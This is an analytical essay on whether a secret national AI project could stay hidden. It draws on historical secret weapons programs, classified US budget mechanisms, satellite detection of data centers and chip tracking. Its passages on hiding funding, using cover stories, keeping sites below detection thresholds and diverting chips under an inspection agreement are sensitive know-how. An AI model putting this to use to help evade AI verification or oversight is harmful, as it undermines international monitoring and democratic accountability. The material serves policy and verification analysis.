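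The Soviet government gave each secret activity a "legend", a cover story with a peaceful or defensive purpose. Most staff did not know what their work was for. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas 2006) describes how the legends worked. If outsiders learned that an institute was studying a dangerous virus, they would be told that it was developing a vaccine. Local officials who asked questions were told that the work was defensive and therefore secret. This was convincing because the Soviet Union really did have a secret defensive program, and officials who had been told about it had little reason to look further. An AI project could use a modest classified program to adapt commercial models as its cover story, which would explain the guards and clearances at a site that was training much more capable models.

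The Soviet biological weapons program was classified more highly than even the nuclear program because it was about to become illegal, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Former scientists recalled compulsory KGB briefings claiming that the same work was secretly under way in the United States, which had in fact closed its own program. Some found the briefings crude, but others may have concluded that their silence was protecting the country.

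According to a Guardian obituary (2001), doubts about Soviet compliance grew in 1979. That year anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological institute, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments still had little idea how big the program was. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He revealed a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

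Britain kept quiet about what it had learned, and the public had no official confirmation of the program until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Pasechnik's name did not appear in the press until 1994. For several years after a rival government found out about the program, newspaper readers would have thought it was still secret.

### Undeclared nuclear programs

Countries that want nuclear weapons have to hide their work from inspectors as well as spies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build any. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under inspection, and that the inspectors missed them. The inspection agreements concentrated on sites that countries declared, partly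 because negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find the others.

Iraq ran part of its nuclear program in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and came close to building a bomb before its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the work. The agency then gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them, but it still relies on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look. Still, Baker finds that no country has acquired nuclear weapons while bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every known attempt was abandoned or discovered in time except North Korea's, and North Korea left the treaty before building its bombs.

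Intelligence agencies can know that a program exists and still misunderstand it. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* quotes a 1992 assessment by David Albright and Mark Hibbs, who concluded that Western agencies knew Iraq was trying to enrich uranium but watched for gas centrifuges, the modern method. They missed Iraq's calutrons, which separate uranium with magnets and which the United States had used in the Manhattan Project. The paper questions this account and raises the possibility that the agencies knew more than they admitted. Analysts who expect a government AI project to copy the leading companies' methods could make the same mistake.

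Iran kept parts of its nuclear program hidden even after the world knew the program existed. Its secret sites at Natanz and Arak became public in 2002, and the one at Fordow in 2009. Yet *Unknown Amad Sites, Prior to the Nuclear Archive Seizure* (Albright and Burkhard, 2021) lists 20 main sites of Iran's former weapons program and reports that nine were completely unknown until 2018, when Israel seized the program's archive. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* notes that in November 2025, after the American and Israeli airstrikes, the IAEA still did not know the exact location of one Iranian enrichment plant.

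People have been the best source of information on hidden programs. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, told MIT News that traditional intelligence had provided better insight into Iran's nuclear program than inspections had. The National Academies call human sources the surest way to find hidden nuclear weapons or materials, and cite Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's undeclared program.

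Researchers disagree about whether intelligence agencies tend to underestimate or overestimate nuclear programs. A study described in Good Authority finds that since the 1960s agencies have underestimated a country's nuclear progress ten times as often as they overestimated it, and that they do worse on larger and more complex programs. But the political scientist Alexander Montgomery sees a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats, according to Koch in *Weapons grade*. These findings may concern different errors, since an agency can miss several facilities and still expect a bomb too soon. Either way, a government shouldn't assume that its rivals will judge its AI project correctly, even if they know where it is.

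The record may also become less useful as technology changes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a contest between tools that help a country hide a nuclear program and tools that help others find it. Rapid progress in AI makes the outcome much harder to predict.

### Which secret went first

The table shows the secret that outsiders learned first in each case. The years are approximate.

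| Program | Staff | Physical plant | Years secret | First secret lost, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | A few inventors and their colleagues | None | 6 for the idea, 27 for GCHQ's role | Feasibility, to everyone, when academics reinvented it |
| Differential cryptanalysis | A small IBM team and some NSA staff | None | 16 | Feasibility and method, to everyone, when academics rediscovered it |
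| British codebreaking | 9,000 | Bletchley, radio stations and decoding machines | 30 from the public, 2 or 3 from Moscow | Existence and some of the level, to the Soviet Union, through a spy |
| NRO | Not published | Satellites, launch sites and ground stations | 10 to the first press mention, 31 officially | Existence, to the American public, through the press |
| Biopreparat | 40,000 | More than 40 sites | 18 for its true size | Existence in part, to foreign governments, after an accident at a military site |
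| Iraq's nuclear program | Thousands | Enrichment plants and laboratories | About 10 for the calutrons | Existence, to Western intelligence agencies |
| Iran's nuclear program | Not published | At least 20 main weapons sites | More than 10, and about 30 for some sites | Existence, to the public, when opponents named two sites |

Outsiders usually learned that the large programs existed well before they learned how big or advanced they were. Biopreparat is the clearest case, because foreign governments had suspicions for ten years and still got its size badly wrong. This suggests that an AI project's capabilities could stay hidden for years after its existence leaked. But an AI project would have a public industry working alongside it, which none of these programs had.

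GCHQ and IBM lost their technical advantages because outsiders solved the same problems, not because of leaks, and more guards would not have prevented that. The Bell report helped Ellis by showing that secure communication without a shared secret key might be possible, much as OpenAI's o1 must have helped DeepSeek.

The number of staff is a poor guide to whether a project will stay secret. Thousands of people at Bletchley Park kept quiet for decades, but a single spy among them was enough to inform Moscow. A small project would give a foreign intelligence service fewer people to recruit, but it would still be vulnerable because the service needs only one of them.

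### The cases missing from the table

These cases are a biased sample, because historians can study only secrets that have come out. Ellis wrote that governments normally release such histories only when secrecy has no further benefit, and he promised to describe only techniques that were already public. Coppersmith refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known about. The military side of the Soviet germ-weapons program remains largely unknown. Evidence is still mixed on whether a flash that an American satellite detected in 1979 was a secret nuclear test.

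Leaving out secrets that are still intact makes secrecy look less durable than it is. But historians also tend to overlook programs that leaked within a year or two, since there is little to write about them, and this makes secrecy look more durable than it is.

This can mislead badly. Suppose many secret programs start at once, each with the same chance of exposure every year, and a historian looks back after 30 years.

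| Chance of exposure each year | True average life of a secret | Average among programs exposed so far | The same average, leaving out those exposed in the first 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 years | 13 years | 16 years |
| 15% | 6 years | 6 years | 11 years |

The historian sees fairly similar averages of 16 and 11 years, even though one group of secrets actually lasts more than five times as long as the other. A prediction based on the seven cases above could easily be half or double the time an AI project would actually stay hidden.

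Baker gives some reasons to think that few large nuclear weapons programs are missing from the record. Governments want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which usually require telling people, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Of the ten countries known to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. Governments have much less reason to reveal a method of breaking ciphers or spying on networks, so most of the missing cases are probably of that kind. An AI project mainly for spying might therefore stay secret longer than the known cases suggest.

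## Check whether the money could be hidden

The Manhattan Project's managers had to improvise ways to get money past Congress. The United States now has a regular system for funding secret work, which hides individual programs well but total spending badly. An AI project's chances of keeping its funding hidden therefore depend mostly on its cost.

### How secret work gets its money

In the president's annual budget request to Congress, part of the Pentagon's share is listed only as "classified programs". For fiscal year 2025, those lines came to $89.9 billion, or 10.6% of the Pentagon's discretionary request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on classified funding. Anyone can look up how much of this money each military department requested and whether it is for research, equipment or operations. But the department that requests the money may not be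 the one that spends it. The Air Force Department's request included $45.1 billion of "pass-through" money for other organizations, and an unknown part of such money goes to intelligence agencies. Lines without the "classified programs" label may also include classified spending.

The government also publishes two intelligence totals. The National Intelligence Program covers the CIA and other strategic intelligence work, and the Military Intelligence Program covers tactical intelligence for the armed forces. Since 2007 the law has required the director of national intelligence to publish, within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year, the amount Congress appropriated for the national program. No law requires publishing the military total. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on intelligence budgeting notes that defense secretaries have chosen to disclose it, with totals going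 back to 2007. A secretary who wanted to hide a fast-growing project in the military program could stop disclosing the total, although people would notice it was missing.

According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the amounts for individual programs are listed in a classified schedule that goes to the president and the appropriations committees of both houses. Defense spending bills have classified annexes too. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its statement on the 2026 bill, uses them to help define each "program, project, and activity", which limits how freely the Pentagon can move the money around.

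The Pentagon runs its most sensitive work as special access programs, which add precautions such as polygraph tests and cover stories. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2013), officials may admit that some of these programs exist, but the existence of others is classified. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees and wait 30 days before starting a special access program. It also required annual reports on each program's milestones and its past and expected costs, but according to notes to the code, this requirement ended after 2021.

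The defense secretary can waive the reporting rules for a program and give the information only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight such legislators. The statute also lists the two defense appropriations subcommittees, so the number could be as high as 12.

Intelligence agencies have a similar arrangement called controlled access programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) describes a 2022 law that requires agencies to notify Congress before creating one and to report its annual funding. The director of national intelligence must also brief the intelligence and appropriations committees at least twice a year on how far each program has met the needs that justified it.

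| Document or briefing | What it discloses | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon budget request | Total for "classified programs", by department and type of spending | Everyone |
| Intelligence totals | One figure for national and one for military intelligence | Everyone |
| Classified schedule and annexes | Amounts for individual programs | The president, the relevant committees and cleared staff |
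| Access program notices and briefings | Purpose, funding and progress | The relevant committees |
| Briefing on a waived program | Cost, milestones and the reason for the waiver | Eight to 12 senior legislators |

Outsiders could estimate the total US intelligence budget even when it was secret. The CIA used to argue in court that publishing the figure could seriously damage national security. Lewis (2005), in *$44 B Intelligence Budget*, recalls using scattered public information in December 2004 to estimate it at about $41 billion. The following year, a senior intelligence official let slip at a conference that it was $44 billion. Congress had already revealed the trend in 1993, when, according to the Federation of American Scientists, it published a bar chart showing how national intelligence spending had changed since the mid-1960s.

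### What a national project would cost

The best public estimate of what a huge national AI project would cost comes from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. It starts from the share of GDP that earlier projects used. The Manhattan Project used 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, and the same share of 2025 GDP would be about $122 billion. NASA used 0.8% at the height of the Apollo program, which would be about $244 billion.

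They then worked out how much computing three years of spending at the Apollo rate would buy:

1. Chips and related hardware take 80% of the money, or about $195 billion a year.
2. In the first year, each dollar buys 22 billion operations per second. This improves by 30% a year, so three years of purchases buy 3.99 times as much as the first year alone (1 + 1.3 + 1.69).
3. The project ends up with hardware capable of about 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second.
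4. A training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, but the project doubles that speed by using less precise numbers.
5. The run therefore performs about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at the original precision, so this hardware equals about 17 million H100s. Berg and Ho also made a second estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales in the United States, at an average of about $230 billion a year, and adding the chips already there. This gave 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of around 3 × 10^29 operations. Their main estimate is 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote, the one for xAI's Grok 3.

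Berg and Ho assumed that the project would have ample money and political support, and they took no firm position on how secret it would be. They warned that developers usually need time for smaller test runs before such a large jump. They examined how much power the project would need and concluded that chips would limit it more.

### Too big for the classified budget

Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for national intelligence in fiscal 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's announcement *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). It appropriated another $27.8 billion for military intelligence, as Edwards (2025) reported in *DOD Reveals $27.8B FY25 Topline Budget for Military Intelligence Program*. An Apollo-sized AI project would cost 2.4 times the total US intelligence budget of $101.1 billion.

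The fiscal 2027 requests are higher, at $81.9 billion in ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and $50.0 billion in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. Even if Congress granted all $131.9 billion, a project that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project would use 92% of it.

| Compared with | Amount | Manhattan share ($122 billion) | Apollo share ($244 billion) |
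|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence appropriations, fiscal 2025 | $101.1 billion | 121% | 241% |
| Intelligence requests, fiscal 2027 | $131.9 billion | 92% | 185% |
| Pentagon "classified programs" request, fiscal 2025 | $89.9 billion | 136% | 271% |
| Senate defense spending bill, fiscal 2027 | $1,072.7 billion | 11% | 23% |
| Planned capital spending by five technology companies, 2026 | $828 billion | 15% | 29% |

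The rows overlap, because the Pentagon's classified lines include much of the intelligence budget. The defense bill is large enough to contain the project, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* shows how hard it would be to hide it there. The committee added about $92 billion to the president's discretionary request and publicly listed what the money was for, including munitions, drones and ships. An Apollo-sized project would need more than two and a half times that amount. Many legislators would see money going somewhere other than the shipyards and bases in their states, and would want to know why.

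The same project would look much less unusual in the private market. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at as much as $828 billion. Amazon alone expected to spend $220 billion, nearly as much as the Apollo-sized project. Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

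Fitzgerald also tracks what companies have actually spent. The four largest spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter. At the third-quarter pace, they would spend $244 billion in about 107 days. When Berg and Ho published their estimate, a project of that size looked like a way to get well ahead of private industry. Now a government that built its own data centers on that budget would be one very large buyer among several, and might have to spend considerably more to take a clear lead.

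Washington could keep some of the cost out of its budget by using chips that companies have already paid for. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI chips under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even without faster construction. But the chips' owners and any customers who lost access would know about the project at once.

Officials could also spread the spending over open programs with innocent-sounding names, much as Congress did in 1944. An Energy Department supercomputer or a subsidy for power plants could serve a secret project without appearing in any classified total. This might hide a few tens of billions of dollars. But each open program has its own auditors, contractors and local politicians, who would expect to see what the money had bought.

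### Adapting an existing model would fit easily

An agency that adapts a company's model can avoid nearly all of these costs, because the company's customers and investors have already paid for the model's development. No agency has published the price of an adaptation project, so the figures below are assumptions for an ambitious one. The chip price of about $45,000 per H100, including its share of the surrounding hardware, comes from Berg and Ho's figure for computing per dollar.

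| Item | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20,000 H100-equivalents at $45,000 | $0.90 billion |
| Buildings, power and other costs | A quarter of the hardware cost | $0.23 billion |
| Staff | 500 people at $500,000 each | $0.25 billion |
| License, data and testing | A guess | $0.30 billion |
| Total | | About $1.7 billion |

Under Berg and Ho's other assumptions, these chips could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. That is roughly a third of what it took to train Grok 3, so the agency could train an existing model much further, but it could not develop a new model close to the size of the Epoch project's.

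The total is 1.7% of the fiscal 2025 intelligence appropriations. Even if the true cost were three times the estimate, the project would take only about 5%. Ordinary year-to-year changes in the totals would also hide it. Intelligence appropriations fell by $5.2 billion between fiscal 2024 and 2025, and outsiders cannot tell which programs shrank. Military intelligence alone then gained $3.1 billion in fiscal 2026, reaching the $30.9 billion reported in Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026).

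Hiding a project that costs $10 billion or $20 billion a year would be harder, but it might still be possible. The administration's request for military intelligence rose from $33.6 billion for fiscal 2026 to $50.0 billion for fiscal 2027, and the department released no details beyond the total. The extra $16.4 billion could be for satellites, drones, AI or anything else that counts as military intelligence. A rival's analysts will certainly have noticed the increase, but they would need other evidence to connect it with an AI project.

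As a rough guide, a classified budget of the present size could absorb about $5 billion a year without outsiders noticing. Up to about $20 billion, they would see an increase they could not explain. A project costing more than $50 billion a year would take around half of what the government now spends on intelligence, and Congress could hardly fund that without debating what it was buying.

### The sales a secret project gives up

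A government that nationalized a leading developer and stopped selling its models would also have to replace the lost revenue. As of May 2026, Anthropic's sales were $47 billion a year, equal to 46% of the fiscal 2025 intelligence appropriations and almost a fifth of the annual cost of the Apollo-sized project.

The true loss would be smaller, because a developer needs many chips to answer its customers' questions, and a secret project could use those chips for research. If half of the revenue went on serving customers, which is an assumption, the state would give up about $23.5 billion a year. That is still more than most secret programs could get. At the rate Anthropic has been growing, the cost of closing such a company to customers could rise quickly while officials decided whether to do it.

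Stopping sales would also reveal the takeover. Businesses that had built products on the company's models would find out the same day and would probably complain to their representatives in Congress.

A classified branch avoids both problems, because the rest of the company keeps selling. A developer with $47 billion in revenue could set aside a tenth of it, or $4.7 billion, for secret work without asking Congress for money. That is nearly three times the estimated cost of the adaptation project. Shareholders would see somewhat higher research costs, but the increase would hardly stand out at a company that already spends heavily on research. An agency that licenses a model also gives up nothing, and the company gains a customer.

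### Legislators instead of investors

Appropriators, like investors, want evidence of results. The twice-yearly briefings on controlled access programs are partly meant to provide it, and the old reports on special access programs had to describe milestones as well as costs.

The managers of a waived program would have to convince about as many legislators as Anthropic had lead investors in its May funding round. A company that has impressed its investors usually wants customers and future investors to hear about it too, so the news spreads. But legislators who have seen a classified demonstration can't repeat what they saw without breaking the rules. The managers of a small project can therefore satisfy the people who fund it without revealing how capable the system is to other developers or, if nobody leaks, to rival states.

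Legislators are also easier to mislead than investors, who can compare a company's claims with its sales and with what outside testers find. A few busy committee members have to rely largely on what the program's staff tell them. The Federation of American Scientists says secrecy seemed to encourage mismanagement in earlier special access programs, including the A-12, a naval aircraft that the Pentagon canceled after spending billions of dollars. In 1991 the House Armed Services Committee concluded that the special access system was "now adversely affecting the national security it is intended to support". The Pentagon has since standardized how it runs these programs, but the Federation says it is impossible to tell whether they have become more successful. So even if an outsider discovers that a secret AI project is lavishly funded, its AI may not be any good.

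A project's funding becomes harder to hide as the project grows. If a demonstration goes well, the committees may double its budget, and a large enough increase will appear in the published totals within about a year. To keep the project hidden, its managers would have to turn down money, which few agencies do willingly.

At $100 billion or more, the administration would have to justify the project to most of Congress. Legislators without access to the classified annexes would be voting on one of the largest items in the federal budget, and they would ask for at least a public account of what the project had achieved. The administration would then face much the same pressure to show results as a company raising money, but China would also hear whatever it said. It could refuse to give details, but it would have to admit that the project existed and give some reason why it deserved so much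 money.

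## Check whether data centers, power and chips could be hidden

Even if an administration quietly got the money through Congress, it would still have to house, cool and power the chips. General Groves could rely on fences and distance to hide what his Manhattan Project plants were for. Today anyone can buy satellite pictures of a remote site, and a research group with no access to secret information has located nearly half of the world's AI computing power.

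### How outsiders find a data center

That group is Epoch AI, which also published the estimate of how large a national project could get. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. When its researchers know only which county a site is in, they look through satellite pictures for freshly cleared land. For example, after The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they found a large clearing in Madison County with buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes they find one site while looking for another, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

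From above, an AI data center could pass for a warehouse if not for its cooling and power equipment. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units usually have to sit outside, on the roof or beside the walls. Rows of diesel generators nearby provide backup power, and a substation connects the site to the grid.

Public records reveal much of the remaining detail. American data centers normally need air quality permits because their diesel generators pollute the air. The applications often include the number and size of the generators, the address, the owner and even blueprints, and many local governments put them online. A government could probably keep the papers for a site on a military base out of public databases, but the cooling equipment would still be visible from above.

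Outsiders also get plenty of warning that a large data center is being built. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that sites took between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power, and free satellite images can show land clearing. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It calls the Manhattan Project analogy "somewhat inapt" because a project this big is much harder to keep secret. But neighbors could also see the Manhattan Project's plants without learning what they were for.

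Epoch AI's database of AI data centers has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and on December 3 the group put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. So perhaps half of the world's AI computing power is still missing from the best public map, although hardly any of its owners are trying to hide it. The gap probably exists mostly because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024.

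The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images and sells its estimates to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Chinese and American intelligence agencies have their own satellites and many more analysts, so they have presumably found much that Epoch AI has not.

### From cooling fans to computing power

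Once Epoch AI has found a site, it uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much computing goes on inside. Jean-Stanislas Denain, one of its researchers, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group often has little direct information about power, and that cooling is a good clue to it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling unit, count the fans and measure them. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products then gives the heat that each unit can remove.
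2. Multiply by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies. The result is the IT power, meaning the electricity that the computers themselves can use.
3. Multiply the IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, to get the power needed by the whole facility.
4. Divide the IT power by what each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment would use. Researchers often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

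One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

The estimates aren't always that good. Based on the specifications, the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. The model's results have been between 77% and 118% of the figures Epoch AI could compare them with, though Epoch had tuned the model on some of those figures. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For each building at Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

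The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. The researchers first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as companies pack more power into the same space.

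An estimate that is off by a factor of two could still be useful to a rival government. Suppose its analysts estimate that a site has the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, that site could perform about 7 × 10^26 operations in a 100-day training run, though the true figure might be half or double that. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The analysts would know that the site could train a model with roughly as much computation as Grok 4, but not whether that model was any better.

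### How much power the chips use

Nvidia rates its server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and a million draw about 1.3 gigawatts, which is more than the city of Seattle uses on average. Including Epoch AI's allowances for other computing equipment and cooling, a site with a million H100s would need 1.7 to 2.0 gigawatts.

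Newer chips do the same work with much less electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site now has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts of IT power. It expects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, which would be about four and a half times the computing power for two thirds more electricity. Chinese chips are less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts.

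| Hardware | IT power per H100-equivalent | IT power for one million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 servers | 1.45 kW | 1.5 GW |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 1.2 kW | 1.2 GW |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 0.44 GW |
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | 2.1 kW | 2.1 GW |

A Chinese project that used only Huawei's chips would need a considerably larger plant than an American project with the same computing power, so it would be easier to spot.

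Better chips also let a site of a given size do more computing each year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since 2024, and its electrical capacity about every ten months. This implies that computing power per megawatt at record-setting sites has grown by about 40% a year. A state could get these gains at a hidden site by replacing its chips, but it would still fall behind the largest public site, whose computing power has more than tripled every year.

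A large data center's power use is also harder to hide in a country that generates less electricity. Microsoft's Fairwater project will need an estimated 3.3 gigawatts when finished. Epoch AI calculates that this is about 0.5% of American electricity generation and 0.25% of China's, but 5% of France's and 9% of Britain's. A British government could hardly connect such a site to the grid without the whole electricity industry finding out.

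Even the United States could not hide a project of the size that Berg and Ho considered. Its computing power, equal to 27 million H100s, would need about 39 gigawatts of IT power with H100 servers, or 12 gigawatts with the hardware expected at Omaha in 2028. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at 11 gigawatts, and the 99 sites in one Epoch AI count had a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling.

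### Counting the chips

Outsiders can also trace chips from their manufacturers, since only a few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think tracking chips is more reliable than hunting for secret data centers. One reason is that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, so a project may not need one very large data center.

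Epoch AI's chip sales database draws on financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales numbers are often secret. The database's January 2026 estimate of global AI compute was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a later version of these records to estimate how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips (78%) to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper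 limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The real limit is probably much lower, because to reach the higher figure, one project would have to own every missing chip and put them all in one place. A million H100s together would also need about as much power as the world's biggest data centers, which outsiders have found.

But the limit applies only to hidden chips, and a secret project doesn't need hidden chips. If an agency rents space in a data center owned by Google or Amazon, the chips it uses are among the 15.7 million with a known owner.

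Militaries also leave procurement records. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and concludes that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. The military had good reason to hide this, since the United States restricts sales of such chips to China.

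Analysts can also compare a country's supply of chips with its known demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips China could have obtained by every route, and a companion article estimates what the country would need to train and run its known models. If supply were much larger than demand, some chips might be in use for unannounced work. But these estimates are so uncertain that only a very large secret project would stand out.

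### How small a site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten also compare the visible signs of data centers of different sizes. They assume about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which is somewhat less than real H100 servers use.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling seen from outside | Data centers worldwide at or above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
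| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

They conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to find. If a state is hiding a site, they can't rule out that one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, though they think the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

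The evidence for the threshold of 10,000 is thin, as the paper acknowledges. It comes from one open-source experiment, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. These results don't show how often it would mistake a factory for a data center, which matters when searching a whole country. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms to check.

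Epoch AI's experience also suggests that 10 megawatts is optimistic for public researchers, since the group says it may be missing many sites under 100 megawatts. Recognizing a data center in a satellite image is easier than knowing where to look. Intelligence agencies may do better than either figure, but outsiders don't know by how much.

Satellites detect cooling equipment, so the detection threshold depends on how much heat a site produces. Ten megawatts of IT power runs about 7,000 H100s, but it would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents with the hardware expected at Omaha in 2028. As chips improve, a site just small enough to miss could therefore have more than three times as much computing power.

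Other methods help mostly when an analyst already suspects a particular place. An electricity company would notice a customer drawing 10 megawatts day and night, but smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines do that too. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. A foreign government would also need to obtain the electricity company's records. Vibration sensors can help confirm that machinery is running underground, but someone has to place them nearby. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building, so intercepting outside communications may not reveal the run.

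How much this matters depends on the project's goal. An agency adapting an existing model with 20,000 H100-equivalents, as in the earlier cost estimate, would need 29 megawatts of IT power with H100s but only about 9 with the 2028 hardware. Outsiders could easily miss a site of that size or mistake it for an ordinary data center.

Training the world's best model from scratch would take far more chips. xAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents for Grok 4, and in late 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden site with at most 100,000 might escape notice, which is only 4% of that. A training run that took the larger cluster 100 days would take the hidden site almost seven years.

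### How much computing power a state could divert

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in July 2026, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China put nearly all their AI chips into data centers that both sides can inspect. China might cheat by setting some chips aside beforehand. The scenario estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Plan A*.

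This estimate assumes that the Chinese effort starts a year before the agreement and is well run, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. The United States might also have strong suspicions but no unambiguous proof. The authors say they still have "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and that members of their team had different intuitions.

In the scenario, even a small percentage of the world's chips is a lot of chips. The median estimate in the discussion is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them. If that is at most 1.4% of the world's total, the total would have to be more than 100 million by then.

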